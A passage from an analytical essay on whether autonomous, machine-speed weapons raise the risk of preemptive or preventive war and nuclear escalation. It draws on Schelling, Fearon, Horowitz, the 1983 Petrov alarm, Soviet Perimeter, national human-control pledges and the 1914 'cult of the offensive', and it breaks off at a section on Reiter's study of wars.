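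In Schelling's terms, a defense of this kind lowers L. If North's loss when struck falls from 20 to 8, it can wait until it thinks an attack is more than 80% likely, rather than 24%. The enemy also gains less by striking first. In Fearon's terms, suppose both fleets can shoot down most of an incoming salvo, but South still has the better software. South's chance of winning might be 0.70 if it strikes first and 0.65 if North does. The acceptable settlements then run from 0.55 to 0.80, a wider range than in any row of the table. North would still do badly in the bargaining, but neither side would have much reason to strike first.

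Around 1960, Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack can respond with care. Fast interceptors are one way for forces to survive.

Defenses can also encourage an attack. If South strikes first and destroys half of North's fleet, North's reply will be small and badly coordinated, and South's interceptors may stop nearly all of it, though they might have let half of a full salvo through. Suppose the interceptors cut South's loss from striking first from 4 to 1 but leave its loss from being struck at 8. South's threshold then falls from 80% to 50%. A moderately good defense may therefore be worse for stability than either a very good one or none, and a government that buys interceptors can't be sure which it is getting until they face a real attack.

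Schelling concluded from this that a country can gain by making its enemy harder to surprise. He compared the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one of them can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. South might likewise be safer if North had better sensors and quicker defenses, because North would then be slower to panic. A defense ministry seems unlikely to request money for this, but the reasoning is sound if South really wants peace.

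### The fear of losing quickly

A year before Johnson's article, Horowitz and colleagues described another way speed could lead to escalation. In their account, autonomous systems win single engagements by reacting sooner, and over many engagements these small gains add up to a faster campaign. The slower country then fears that it could lose before its leaders have decided what to do, or even before they notice that they are losing. Time for sustained thought helps governments step back from war. Without it, leaders who believe their regime or their control of nuclear weapons is in danger might escalate preemptively, and in the worst case use nuclear weapons first.

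Most of this concerns a war that has already begun, which makes it easier to believe than Johnson's version. The main thing a country loses by attacking by mistake is peace, and a country already at war has lost that. If North loses 1 instead of 4 by striking an enemy that would have held back, and still loses 20 if it is struck, its threshold is only 7%, so almost any suspicion would be enough for it to strike. The calculation changes if the next step is nuclear, because the loss from a mistaken strike would then be far greater than 1.

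A fast war probably makes being struck worse, even if a government's chance of winning is 35% whether the war takes a day or a year. In a short war, the government loses the opportunity to call on allies, move its forces, or ask for terms before it is defeated.

But machine speed may also discourage some leaders from starting a war if it makes battles more decisive. Fearon distinguishes better odds for the attacker from two other things people mean by an offensive advantage. One is that attacking takes fewer resources than defending, which narrows the range of possible settlements but can't eliminate it by itself. The other is that new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less so, which can make war less attractive to both sides if they care most about survival. For example, leaders might value holding half the strait at 0.80 and all of it at 1. A slow war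 that usually leaves each side with half is worth 0.65 to them after subtracting the losses from fighting. A fast war that gives everything to one side on a coin toss is worth 0.35.

Leaders might not reason so calmly. Horowitz notes that time pressure makes people rely on quick, intuitive judgment, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1 thinking. That would make leaders more like Schelling's nervous householder than his calculating players. But Horowitz also argues that many predictions of disaster assume that governments will act against their own interests.

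The 2019 paper also gives reasons why automation might calm a crisis. Software that sorts through sensor data could show leaders what the enemy's forces are doing almost as it happens, and reassure them that no surprise attack is under way. An enemy that knows it is being watched also has less reason to try one. Horowitz and colleagues add that some automation may help when one side has it and do harm when both do. If only South automates, its leaders may gain time to think, but if both sides use the same technology to react at machine speed, each gives the other less time. The paper refers to Schelling's phrase "premium on haste", which describes the problem better than "speed" does, because a fast force creates such a premium only if the enemy must act first to avoid disaster.

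### A lead that will not last

A side with a speed advantage can still have a reason to attack if it expects to lose that advantage. This preventive motive can exist even when striking first brings no advantage in battle.

Suppose South has a 0.65 chance of winning a war this year, whichever side strikes first. By next year North will have copied the software, and South's chance will be 0.50 from then on. War would cause South losses equal to 0.15 of the strait's total value, and South counts the coming year as a tenth of that total. If South attacks now, it can expect 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50 of the total value.

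If South waits, North can offer it the entire strait for this year, which is worth 0.10. From next year on, North will be able to push South down to the smallest share it would accept instead of fighting, which is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. That share of the remaining nine tenths of the value is worth about 0.32. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.42 in total, so South does better to attack.

North could avoid the war by promising an even split in later years. That would raise the value of waiting to 0.55, and South would keep the peace. But once North is as strong as South, it will have every reason to demand more, and South knows this. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later.

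Powell traces both preventive wars and wars over first-strike advantages to large, rapid shifts in power. Software that spreads easily may cause such shifts, and Horowitz and colleagues think AI could narrow the gap between strong and weak countries. That would help North in the long run, but in the meantime South would have a lead that it expected to lose, perhaps soon. If the lead were likely to last only a few weeks, though, South would hardly have time to plan a war before losing it.

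Before South's drones enter service, North may instead have the motive to attack. Its odds are better today than they will be next year, so it may consider attacking while South's fleet still waits for orders from its operators. Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes prevent this by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away. South could promise to keep its operators in the loop, but North couldn't check whether South kept that promise.

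Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common and more important than preemptive ones. If he is right, the dangerous period may be the years when one side has machine-speed weapons and the other is about to get them.

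## What changes when nuclear forces are exposed

Until now, North has risked only its drones and its share of the strait. Suppose it also has forty nuclear missiles on trucks that drive around the interior, and two nuclear-armed submarines, one of them usually at sea. South has nuclear weapons too, some of which would survive any attack. If South's drones could destroy North's missiles, then by waiting North might lose its ability to retaliate, which is the main thing that deters South from attacking. North would then lose much more than a fleet if it were struck first.

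### How drones could reach nuclear forces

Johnson describes four ways swarms could threaten nuclear forces. They could search for mobile launchers and the command posts that serve them. They could help missiles find their targets and get past defenses. They could knock out radars and warning sensors to clear the way for a larger attack, or hunt missile submarines together with uncrewed boats and submersibles.

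Some of these attacks can disable North's missiles without destroying them, by blocking the launch order. Even a small drone can wreck an antenna needed to relay that order. In practically every nuclear-armed state, one leader seems to have the authority to order a nuclear attack (Wellerstein 2020). An enemy might therefore disable an arsenal by killing that leader or cutting the leader's communications, which strategists call decapitation.

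In an attack on mobile launchers and submarines, software would help mainly with finding them. A truck-mounted launcher survives by moving, so an hour-old satellite picture of it is of little use. Horowitz describes drones that watch from overhead for long periods and algorithms that combine their video with other data fast enough to follow a launcher in nearly real time. At sea, sensors placed in advance in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect a passing submarine.

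South might also threaten North's nuclear forces without meaning to. If it destroys a coastal radar that both guides North's aircraft over the strait and detects incoming nuclear missiles, North loses part of its nuclear warning and can't tell whether South intended that. Johnson expects the United States, China and Russia to have strong incentives to attack such dual-purpose systems early in a war. He adds that American submersibles sent to hunt only China's ordinary attack submarines might still alarm Chinese commanders, because China has few missile submarines.

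### Launch on warning, delegation and striking first

A government that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders can prepare to fire sooner. One option is launch on warning, which means launching when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before anything has landed. The government's missiles escape destruction, but its leaders have to decide within minutes, based only on sensor data.

Advance delegation, also called pre-delegation, means authorizing lower-level commanders beforehand to launch in certain circumstances, such as losing contact with the capital. It protects against decapitation, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

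The third choice is a preemptive nuclear strike. Johnson thinks pressure on a state's nuclear forces could lead it to adopt launch on warning or even strike first, and describes the predicament as "use-them-or-lose-them". Horowitz thinks fear of a very fast defeat could also encourage states to delegate authority in advance.

A state must be much more afraid to strike first than to do either of the other two, as Schelling's comparison of two mistakes shows. Suppose North counts peace as a loss of 0. Attacking a South that would have kept the peace is a loss of 90, because South's surviving weapons would retaliate. A war in which both attack at once is a loss of 95, and waiting until South has launched a disarming nuclear attack is a loss of 100. North should then strike first only if it is about 95% sure that South will attack. If South would only disarm North with drones, and North's leaders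 put that loss at 60, striking first makes no sense even if they are certain the attack is coming.

Fear of losing its nuclear weapons would lead a government to strike first only if losing them would be about as bad as a nuclear war. It might be for a ruler who expects to be overthrown and killed afterwards. Most frightened governments would probably adopt launch on warning or delegate launch authority to officers instead, because they can do either without deciding to go to war. A false alarm or a panicking officer could then start a nuclear war.

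### Is the threat real?

Johnson argues that even if swarms couldn't carry out a disarming attack and nobody intended one, the "mere perception" of a threat to nuclear forces would create distrust, especially where one side is much weaker.

Suppose South's attack has a 95% chance of destroying each of North's forty nuclear launchers, and each succeeds or fails independently. South has only about a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. Two nuclear missiles can destroy two cities, and that risk would deter South from attacking. But North's generals may still fear an attack that would leave them with about two missiles, and put all forty on launch on warning.

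Horowitz objects that the real chance of success would be much lower, because South would have to destroy the launchers as well as locate them. It would have to track all the trucks at once across a large country while North was hiding them, send the positions to its weapons, and hit the trucks before they moved. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometers an hour needs 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometers, and a truck doing 60 kilometers an hour can be 20 kilometers away by then.

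This objection is weaker if an armed drone is already circling above the truck, because finding and hitting the target then take seconds and machine speed matters a good deal. But South would need dozens of these drones deep inside North, and North would presumably shoot at them.

Submarines are even harder to find. Horowitz points out that an underwater drone has to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time with little room for batteries, and that communicating underwater is difficult. Even finding British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take a very large number of sensors. Johnson reports similar doubts, but he also quotes John Gower, a retired British admiral who thinks a fairly even spread of sensors might be enough for a workable search of the open ocean. Most of the obstacles are physical, so better software alone wouldn't remove them.

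The same disagreement appears in writing about far more capable AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the worry that such AI could locate and destroy submarines and mobile launchers, and cite Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat the attempt. They add that groundless fears might still make states quick to fire in a crisis. Horowitz's argument is stronger on the technical question, but that doesn't determine what North will believe. The officers who hide launchers probably know how hard they are to find, but their political leaders may not.

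Horowitz also objects that armed forces are likely to resist automating nuclear decisions, because they want weapons they can control and that work, and because software is hard to test for a war that has never happened. His evidence is mostly American, and he helped make such policy at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He argues further that nuclear-armed countries already plan for losing a conventional war, so a quick defeat need not undermine deterrence unless the fighting damages command systems that conventional and nuclear forces share.

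He is right that faster detection gives leaders more time to think, but an earlier warning of a hypersonic missile is also vaguer. Johnson notes that such a missile can maneuver, so a country that detects one early may not know whether it is the target, what the missile will hit, or whether the warhead is nuclear.

### A secure power and an insecure one

Horowitz thinks both the alarming and the reassuring arguments can be correct at different stages of a technology's development, and that the risk is greatest while people overestimate the technology. He also expects that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A state that doubts it could retaliate may accept an unreliable system because the alternative looks worse.

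The United States has secure nuclear forces. Its submarines would survive almost any attack, so its leaders gain little by automating a response. When the Air Force was developing the B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear forces said he wanted a crew on board, particularly for nuclear missions. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that putting AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

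North Korea is one of Horowitz's examples of a state that might be tempted. It has few weapons, an enemy with excellent sensors, and a single leader whose death could paralyze its forces. Its 2022 law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. "Automatic" may mean standing orders to officers rather than software, but either way this is the kind of posture one would expect under Horowitz's condition.

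Russia fits the condition less well, because it has a large arsenal and missile submarines yet has worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that could in theory wait off an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's sense that its conventional forces are inferior, which stretches the condition to cover a different weakness. He treats the condition as a prediction to be tested in the coming years.

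Better submarine tracking may backfire on the country that does it. The US Navy's research office set up Task Force Ocean to gather ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people can. Success would be useful in a war, but every submarine the Navy was able to follow might give that submarine's owner another reason to consider launch on warning.

### The 1983 alarm

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Oko showed only a handful of missiles, and Petrov thought an American attack would be much larger, so he correctly reported a malfunction.

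The Petrov case counts against launch on warning. The system was quick to report an attack, but it was wrong, and it helped that a person doubted the report. Horowitz fears that software could remove this protection in two ways. A government that trusts its warning algorithm might reduce the number of watch officers or eliminate them, or a future officer in Petrov's position might simply believe the screen. Training data is also a problem, because nobody has recordings of real nuclear attacks and developers have to simulate them.

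But one false alarm can't show how close the world came to war. If Petrov had reported an attack, other officers and then the Soviet leaders would still have had to believe it, and nobody knows whether they would have. The alarm also involved no machine learning, and a better system might not have raised it.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate if its leaders were dead. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the leadership was still active. If the link was down, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker.

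Most accounts roughly match this description, but Horowitz notes that experts dispute the details and whether Perimeter was ever fully deployed. In this version, the system would automatically transfer launch authority that had been delegated in advance, but a person would still decide whether to launch.

Perimeter supports Horowitz's condition only if confidence in retaliation includes confidence in command. A country can have a very large arsenal and still feel insecure. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, but a decapitating strike could have removed its ability to order their use.

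The system may also have been safer than the alternative. Petrov's alarm wouldn't have triggered it, because no bomb had exploded and the link to Moscow was working. Leaders who know that their forces will retaliate even if they are killed can wait out a doubtful warning. With Perimeter, the Soviet government responded to its fear of a first strike without striking first. However, a sensor fault combined with a broken link could have left one official in a bunker to decide whether to launch.

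### Automation as a threat

A state might also automate its nuclear forces to intimidate others. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but the consequences would not stop a machine from launching. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes such threats more convincing.

British participants in the three experiments imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. They read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft on Russian troops there, then an explicit threat to answer such an attack with at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the threat, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack.

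In the first experiment, 800 members of the public each read one of the two explicit threats. On average, those who read the automated version put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher. About 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. They also rated an accidental launch 13 points more likely. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would have the final say. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

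In the third experiment, 117 members of Parliament read both versions. Their estimates of the chance of nuclear use showed no real difference (38.5% with Putin deciding and 39.1% with the machine), but they were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the machine made the members less sure of their estimates, or gave them a better excuse for backing down in front of voters.

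The politicians' answers matter most, and they show at best a modest advantage for automation. In the story given to participants, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the system was on, which a real government would struggle to prove about its own software. Still, the experiments suggest that a state that is sure it could retaliate might automate to win a confrontation, a motive that Horowitz's condition leaves out. Perimeter wasn't an example of this, because Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War and so couldn't use it to frighten an opponent.

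### Who has promised human control

By 2026, seven of the nine nuclear powers had publicly supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, except for India's, which is as reported in News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

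| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop in all cases, for informing and for carrying out the president's decisions (May 2026) |
| Britain and France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions (2022) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role, under the top leaders' oversight (2026) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) |
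| India | Humans should take the decision (October 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions on use and urges all nuclear powers to endorse it |
| Israel, North Korea | None listed |

The American, British and French promises cover the information that reaches a leader, so they would seem to require a person to assess warnings, as Petrov did. The Chinese and Indian wording covers only the decision, so a country could comply while using a fully automatic warning system. Countries have not agreed on what the terms mean, and SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that national positions and basic phrases such as "human control" remained unclear.

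On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps for managing those risks, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). At a conference in early December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to ensure human control of all weapons, but all nine had boycotted the meeting, WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports.

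A state can keep every one of these promises and still launch by mistake. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) argues that, whether or not a person makes the final decision, errors can spread undetected through a complex system, and the system can process information faster than people can supervise it. The person deciding may also have little advice. Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes American exercises and real missile alerts in which key advisers often didn't get word in time. Sometimes none of them joined the emergency call, which left the decision to the president and the head of Strategic Command, whose job is to explain the options.

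## Who believes in the speed advantage, and why a false belief can matter

On March 30, 2016, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work said at an event in Washington that the United States would not give machines the authority to kill. He added that it might face a competitor more willing to delegate to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. His remarks express a mild form of the preemption argument's fourth premise, that leaders on the slower side believe in the speed advantage and fear it.

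The Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* reports that Work expected such a competitor because authoritarian governments might prefer weapons that act independently, to keep the power to act in the hands of a few leaders. A few months earlier, in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) had called this a hypothesis and offered two pieces of evidence. Soviet planners had wanted to automate their whole system for finding and striking targets, and Russia's top general had said that a fully robotic unit might soon be able to fight by itself. This evidence shows interest, but not that Russia had such a unit or that the unit would win.

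Robert Work thought people working with machines would beat machines alone. He cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three computers defeated both grandmasters and chess programs. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, was less sure. In August 2016 he warned that the United States might put itself at a disadvantage by insisting on human control, according to a news report reposted by Hurst (2016), in *Should US Unleash War Robots?* The best chess programs now gain little from a human partner, which supports Kendall's doubts, but chess programs don't have to avoid hitting civilian helicopters.

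Work made an exception for events too fast for people to react to, such as cyberattacks, electronic warfare and incoming missiles. He also told the March audience that his strategy was meant to "reduce any incentive for preemption" and, if war came, to end it quickly, before it became nuclear. Pellerin (2016) reported both aims in *Work*, an article for the Pentagon's news service. The two aims may conflict, because Horowitz expects a country that is losing very quickly to take risks with its nuclear weapons.

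### "Speed wins"

Official language has since become stronger. In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins." Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that speed "defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

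Speed in the strategy mostly means speed of adoption. Hegseth wants new commercial AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and a board that meets monthly to waive any requirement not set by law. The strategy comes closest to combat in a project that would use AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain, and in a plan for the department to track "operational cycle time." It doesn't discuss how fast a weapon should react or whether a person should approve each shot.

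Hegseth accepts that moving fast is risky, but he wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend. He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. Work had taken nearly the opposite view in an interview with Breaking Defense (2017). He said nobody had yet seen how large numbers of narrow AI systems would interact across a network, and he expected the Pentagon's slow operational tests to provide part of the answer. If armed forces test less, they will also know less about whether speed helps them win.

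The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has a similar rationale. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, announcing it in September, said Ukraine's lesson was the need for a system that maximizes the ability to adapt. The mission statement in a November 30 memo refers to cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers and to "winning the cost exchange," or destroying things that cost more than the weapons do. Hegseth raises the same concern in his founding memo, arguing that cheap, precise weapons now threaten expensive ships and aircraft (Military Times, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, 2026).

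The command doesn't exist yet. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7 and to have the command operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command without a new law, but that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require one. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not include such a law in this year's defense bill.

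An army that can rewrite its drones' software in a week has a large advantage over one that needs a year. But this kind of speed gives neither army a reason to attack on a particular day. If anything, it gives the slower army a motive to attack preventively, because it will be further behind next year.

None of these statements recommends attacking first. They range from the claim that speed helps to the claim that a country without it will lose. The Cipher Brief writer quoted earlier makes one of the strongest claims, that America's adversaries are moving toward machine speed faster than the United States is. The writer's figures for this are about hackers, who now exploit newly disclosed software flaws within a day, compared with about a year in 2021. On weapons, the writer says only that adversaries "may not accept" the limits that human decisions impose.

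Governments keep their war plans secret, so public statements are weak evidence about them. American planners wanted an opening strike that would paralyze Iran, but the United States was much stronger, so fear of a faster enemy doesn't explain its attack.

### Chinese writing on intelligentized war

Chinese officers use the word "intelligentized" for war in which AI is as central as engines were to mechanized war and computer networks to "informatized" war. China's 2019 defense white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. In 2018 Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms company Norinco, predicted that no people would fight on future battlefields and that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. His prediction was premature, but it was as confident as any of Hegseth's statements. Gregory Allen, then at CNAS, recorded it in *Understanding China's AI Strategy*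 (2019).

The Chinese idea closest to a case for striking first is "multi-domain precision warfare." The Pentagon's 2022 report on China's armed forces describes it as using big data and AI to quickly find weak points in the American military network, and then hitting them with precise strikes. Such strikes would probably work best as an opening attack, before the Americans had dispersed their forces or switched to backup links, but they could also follow an American attack. The report's description is also a rival's account of Chinese thinking.

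Chinese thinking about the first shot is also older than military AI. China officially promises to strike only after an enemy has struck. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by Chinese military scholars that appeared in English in 2005, distinguishes a political first shot from a military one. Under this distinction, a country that violates China's sovereignty has already fired the first political shot, and China may fire the first military one. A Chinese commander who wanted to attack first could use this argument to justify it, without a theory about machine speed.

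Some Chinese writers and officials warn about escalation. One official told Allen that AI would lower the threshold for military action because attackers would risk fewer casualties, a point Altmann and Sauer also made. In 2020, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and John Allen, the retired general who had helped popularize "hyperwar" three years earlier, wrote a joint article about reducing the dangers of AI in war. In a 2021 position paper, the Chinese government urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and listed strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the dangers. The warning could still be right even though a government that thinks it is behind has an obvious interest in urging restraint.

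Many Chinese specialists think China is behind in military AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found defense experts worried about poor data, weak networks and untrustworthy software. Meanwhile, American officials were warning that China was catching up or pulling ahead. Experts in each country know their own military's failures in detail but see their rival's weapons mainly in parades and announcements.

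### What an outsider can see

Even insiders misjudge how much autonomy a force allows. War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), written by a former Pentagon official whose office revised the directive on such weapons, describes how people misread the original version. Campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was hoarding killer robots, while many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive banned autonomous weapons. Both groups were wrong, and the directive didn't require a human in the loop for each attack either. Foreign analysts have a harder task, because they have to judge software they have never seen, whereas the directive was a public document in plain English.

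North's analysts could learn something about South's drones by jamming their radio links. A drone that still found and attacked a target would not need an operator. If it flew home, South might have set it to do so in peacetime and might change that setting in war. A drone's wreck would show whether it carried a powerful processor, but not how South would program its drones next month. Horowitz writes that the level of autonomy is "not directly observable" and that it is hard to convince a rival that a software failure was an accident.

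Planners have reasons to assume the worst when faced with this doubt. If North prepares for autonomous drones and South's turn out to need operators, North has wasted some money, but it may lose its fleet if it wrongly assumes that South's drones need operators. Work said in 2015 that the American defense program was built around what potential adversaries could do, "not necessarily intentions." That is sensible for one country, but when both do it, each assumes the other has done what it only could do, and prepares for it. North then takes its operators out of the loop, which gives South's analysts better evidence for assuming the worst about North.

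Secrecy makes rivals more likely to overestimate a country's weapons, and sometimes that is the intent. Robert Work wanted to reveal some weapons to deter rivals and conceal others for use in war, and he wanted competitors to wonder "what's behind the black curtain." A rival that overestimates the hidden weapons may be deterred, or it may start building the weapons it thinks the other side has.

A rival can also underestimate a weapon because it cannot see the software. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes Horowitz's imaginary version of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, in which autonomous American warships would fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the blockade line. The threat might stop the Soviet ships, but only if Moscow believed the software was really in control. If Moscow thought Washington was bluffing, the Soviet ships would sail on and the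 American warships would fire on them.

Overestimating an opponent's weapons can change a state's decision about whether to strike. In the earlier example, North's threshold for striking was an 80% chance of attack if being struck would mean a loss of 8, and 24% if it would mean a loss of 20. Suppose the true loss is 8, but analysts who overrate South's drones put it at 20. If North thinks the chance of attack is 40%, their mistake leads it to strike when it should have waited.

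But the same analysts will probably also overrate how fast South can hit back. In the earlier example, that raised the threshold to 56%, so North waits. A false belief in the enemy's speed usually causes a preemptive strike only if leaders also believe they can strike the enemy before its speed matters.

### Horowitz's three stages

Horowitz describes how beliefs about a new technology tend to change as it matures. In the first stage, which he calls the automation bias period, people think the technology works better than it does. His example is a driver who follows a map app off a bridge. In the second stage, the trust gap, the technology has improved but people trust it too little, often because early accidents put them off. For example, Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to repeating rifles that were already good enough to use. In the last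 stage, calibration, experience has brought expectations into line with what the technology can do.

The model resembles the consulting firm Gartner's "hype cycle" for business technology. Horowitz presents the model as notional and notes that expectations of some products, such as DVD players, simply rose along with their quality. People in the same organization can also be at different stages. He and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence, so a minister who has seen two demonstrations of a swarm may trust it more than the engineers who built it do.

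Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous, partly because armed forces may take chances in a crisis if they believe AI lets them see everything the enemy does. He writes mainly about nuclear forces and about people's trust in their own systems. The preemption argument also depends on what leaders think of the enemy's systems, which they may trust much more or much less than their own.

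If South is overconfident about its own drones, it may attack because it sees an opportunity for an easy victory, even if it doesn't fear North. If North distrusts its own software but overrates South's, it will be frightened but will also doubt that its opening salvo would work, so it seems more likely to disperse its fleet or look for allies. The worst case is probably that both governments overrate the technology in general and believe that whoever launches first will win. Both then have the gunslingers' incentive to shoot first, even if half the missiles would in fact miss.

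The trust gap is safer in this respect, because leaders who doubt their swarms are less likely to go to war relying on them. But Horowitz points out that such leaders may also ignore good software that would have exposed a false alarm.

Calibration corrects only mistaken beliefs. If either of two fleets of fragile drones with accurate missiles really can destroy the other in one salvo, well-informed leaders will see the advantage of firing first. They also may not stay well informed for long, because an estimate of South's software from March may be out of date by June without North being able to tell.

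Hegseth's strategy seems to fit the first stage, as does some staff's reliance on Maven before the strike on the school in Minab. But Horowitz offers no way to measure which stage a country is in, and officials seeking funding have reasons to sound more confident than they are.

### The cult of the offensive

Europe before 1914 is the standard case of armed forces that shared a false belief about war. In the summer 1984 issue of the journal International Security, Stephen Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* and Jack Snyder's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* argued that European general staffs greatly overrated attack at a time when machine guns, barbed wire and railroads favored defense. On August 22, 1914, about 27,000 French soldiers died, many of them while attacking.

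Railroads are the closest parallel to machine speed. They let every army move faster, and planners concluded that the army that mobilized first could strike before its enemy was ready. Once the fighting began, however, railroads saved more time for the defender, who could bring up reserves by train behind its own lines while the attacker had to advance on foot past wrecked track.

According to Van Evera, the mistaken belief made war more likely. Governments thought conquest was easy, so they wanted more territory for safety and feared any shift in power. They also thought delay was disastrous. On July 31, 1914, the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that each day's delay in calling up reservists would lose at least 15 kilometers of territory. German planners meant to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia finished its slower mobilization, so they had very little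 time for diplomacy.

Snyder was more interested in why professionals made such a mistake. He argued that armies like offensive plans because an attacker can fight the way it prepared to, and because a decisive attack justifies a large and independent army. French officers also wanted to resist politicians at home who planned to rely on reservists, and it helped that an all-out attack seemed to require long-serving soldiers. Civilian leaders who might have questioned the plans often didn't know them well enough.

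Historians have challenged this account in several ways. Michael Howard's *Men against Fire*, which appeared in the same issue, showed that officers knew how deadly modern rifles and guns were. They had studied the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, in which Japanese infantry attacked entrenched Russians and won despite very heavy losses. They concluded that troops with enough discipline could still attack, though with heavy losses. This lesson was a poor guide to 1914.

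A more damaging objection comes from the political scientist Keir Lieber, who drew on historians such as Stig Förster to argue in 2007 that German commanders did not expect a short and easy war. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the General Staff in 1914, had told the Kaiser years earlier to expect a long, exhausting struggle. If Lieber is right, Germany's leaders chose war for other reasons, such as fear of Russia's growing strength, and an accurate view of the strength of defense might not have stopped them. Scott Sagan had argued in 1986 that the offensive plans also served alliances, because Russia had to attack Germany quickly to relieve France, however strong the defense was.

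Given these objections, Van Evera and Snyder explain the war plans better than the decision to fight. Joffre's warning is still good evidence that a commander could put pressure on a government by estimating what would be lost by waiting one day, though he had strong reasons to want his reservists called up.

Some of this applies to military AI. Officers again have to judge a new kind of fighting from other people's wars, and they may draw the wrong lessons about battles between swarms from a success against trucks in Ukraine, as their predecessors did from Manchuria. The belief that speed decides wars will again benefit organizations, by making it easier for a new command and its suppliers to raise money, and Snyder would expect them to hold it sincerely.

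Today's doctrine is different, though. French officers before 1914 openly taught that attack was the answer to almost every situation. Today's officials praise quick reaction and adaptation, which a defender can also use, and the autonomous weapons with the longest record shoot down incoming missiles. Armed forces also get evidence faster than the general staffs did, because drones fail in Ukraine every day and observers can ask why.

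Mobilization also took days and happened in public, so governments could watch reservists report to their depots, count the trains and protest before the shooting started. South could switch its drones to autonomous mode in a moment, without moving them. North would therefore see no event that could set off a panic like Joffre's, but it also couldn't confirm by watching that South was still waiting for human orders.

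## Whether leaders strike first out of fear: history, wargames and experiments

Joffre wanted France to call up its reservists, a step short of attacking. The fifth premise of the preemption argument is about leaders who order a strike because they think the enemy is about to attack. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (International Security, 1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for wars that began this way and found only three.

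### Three wars out of 67

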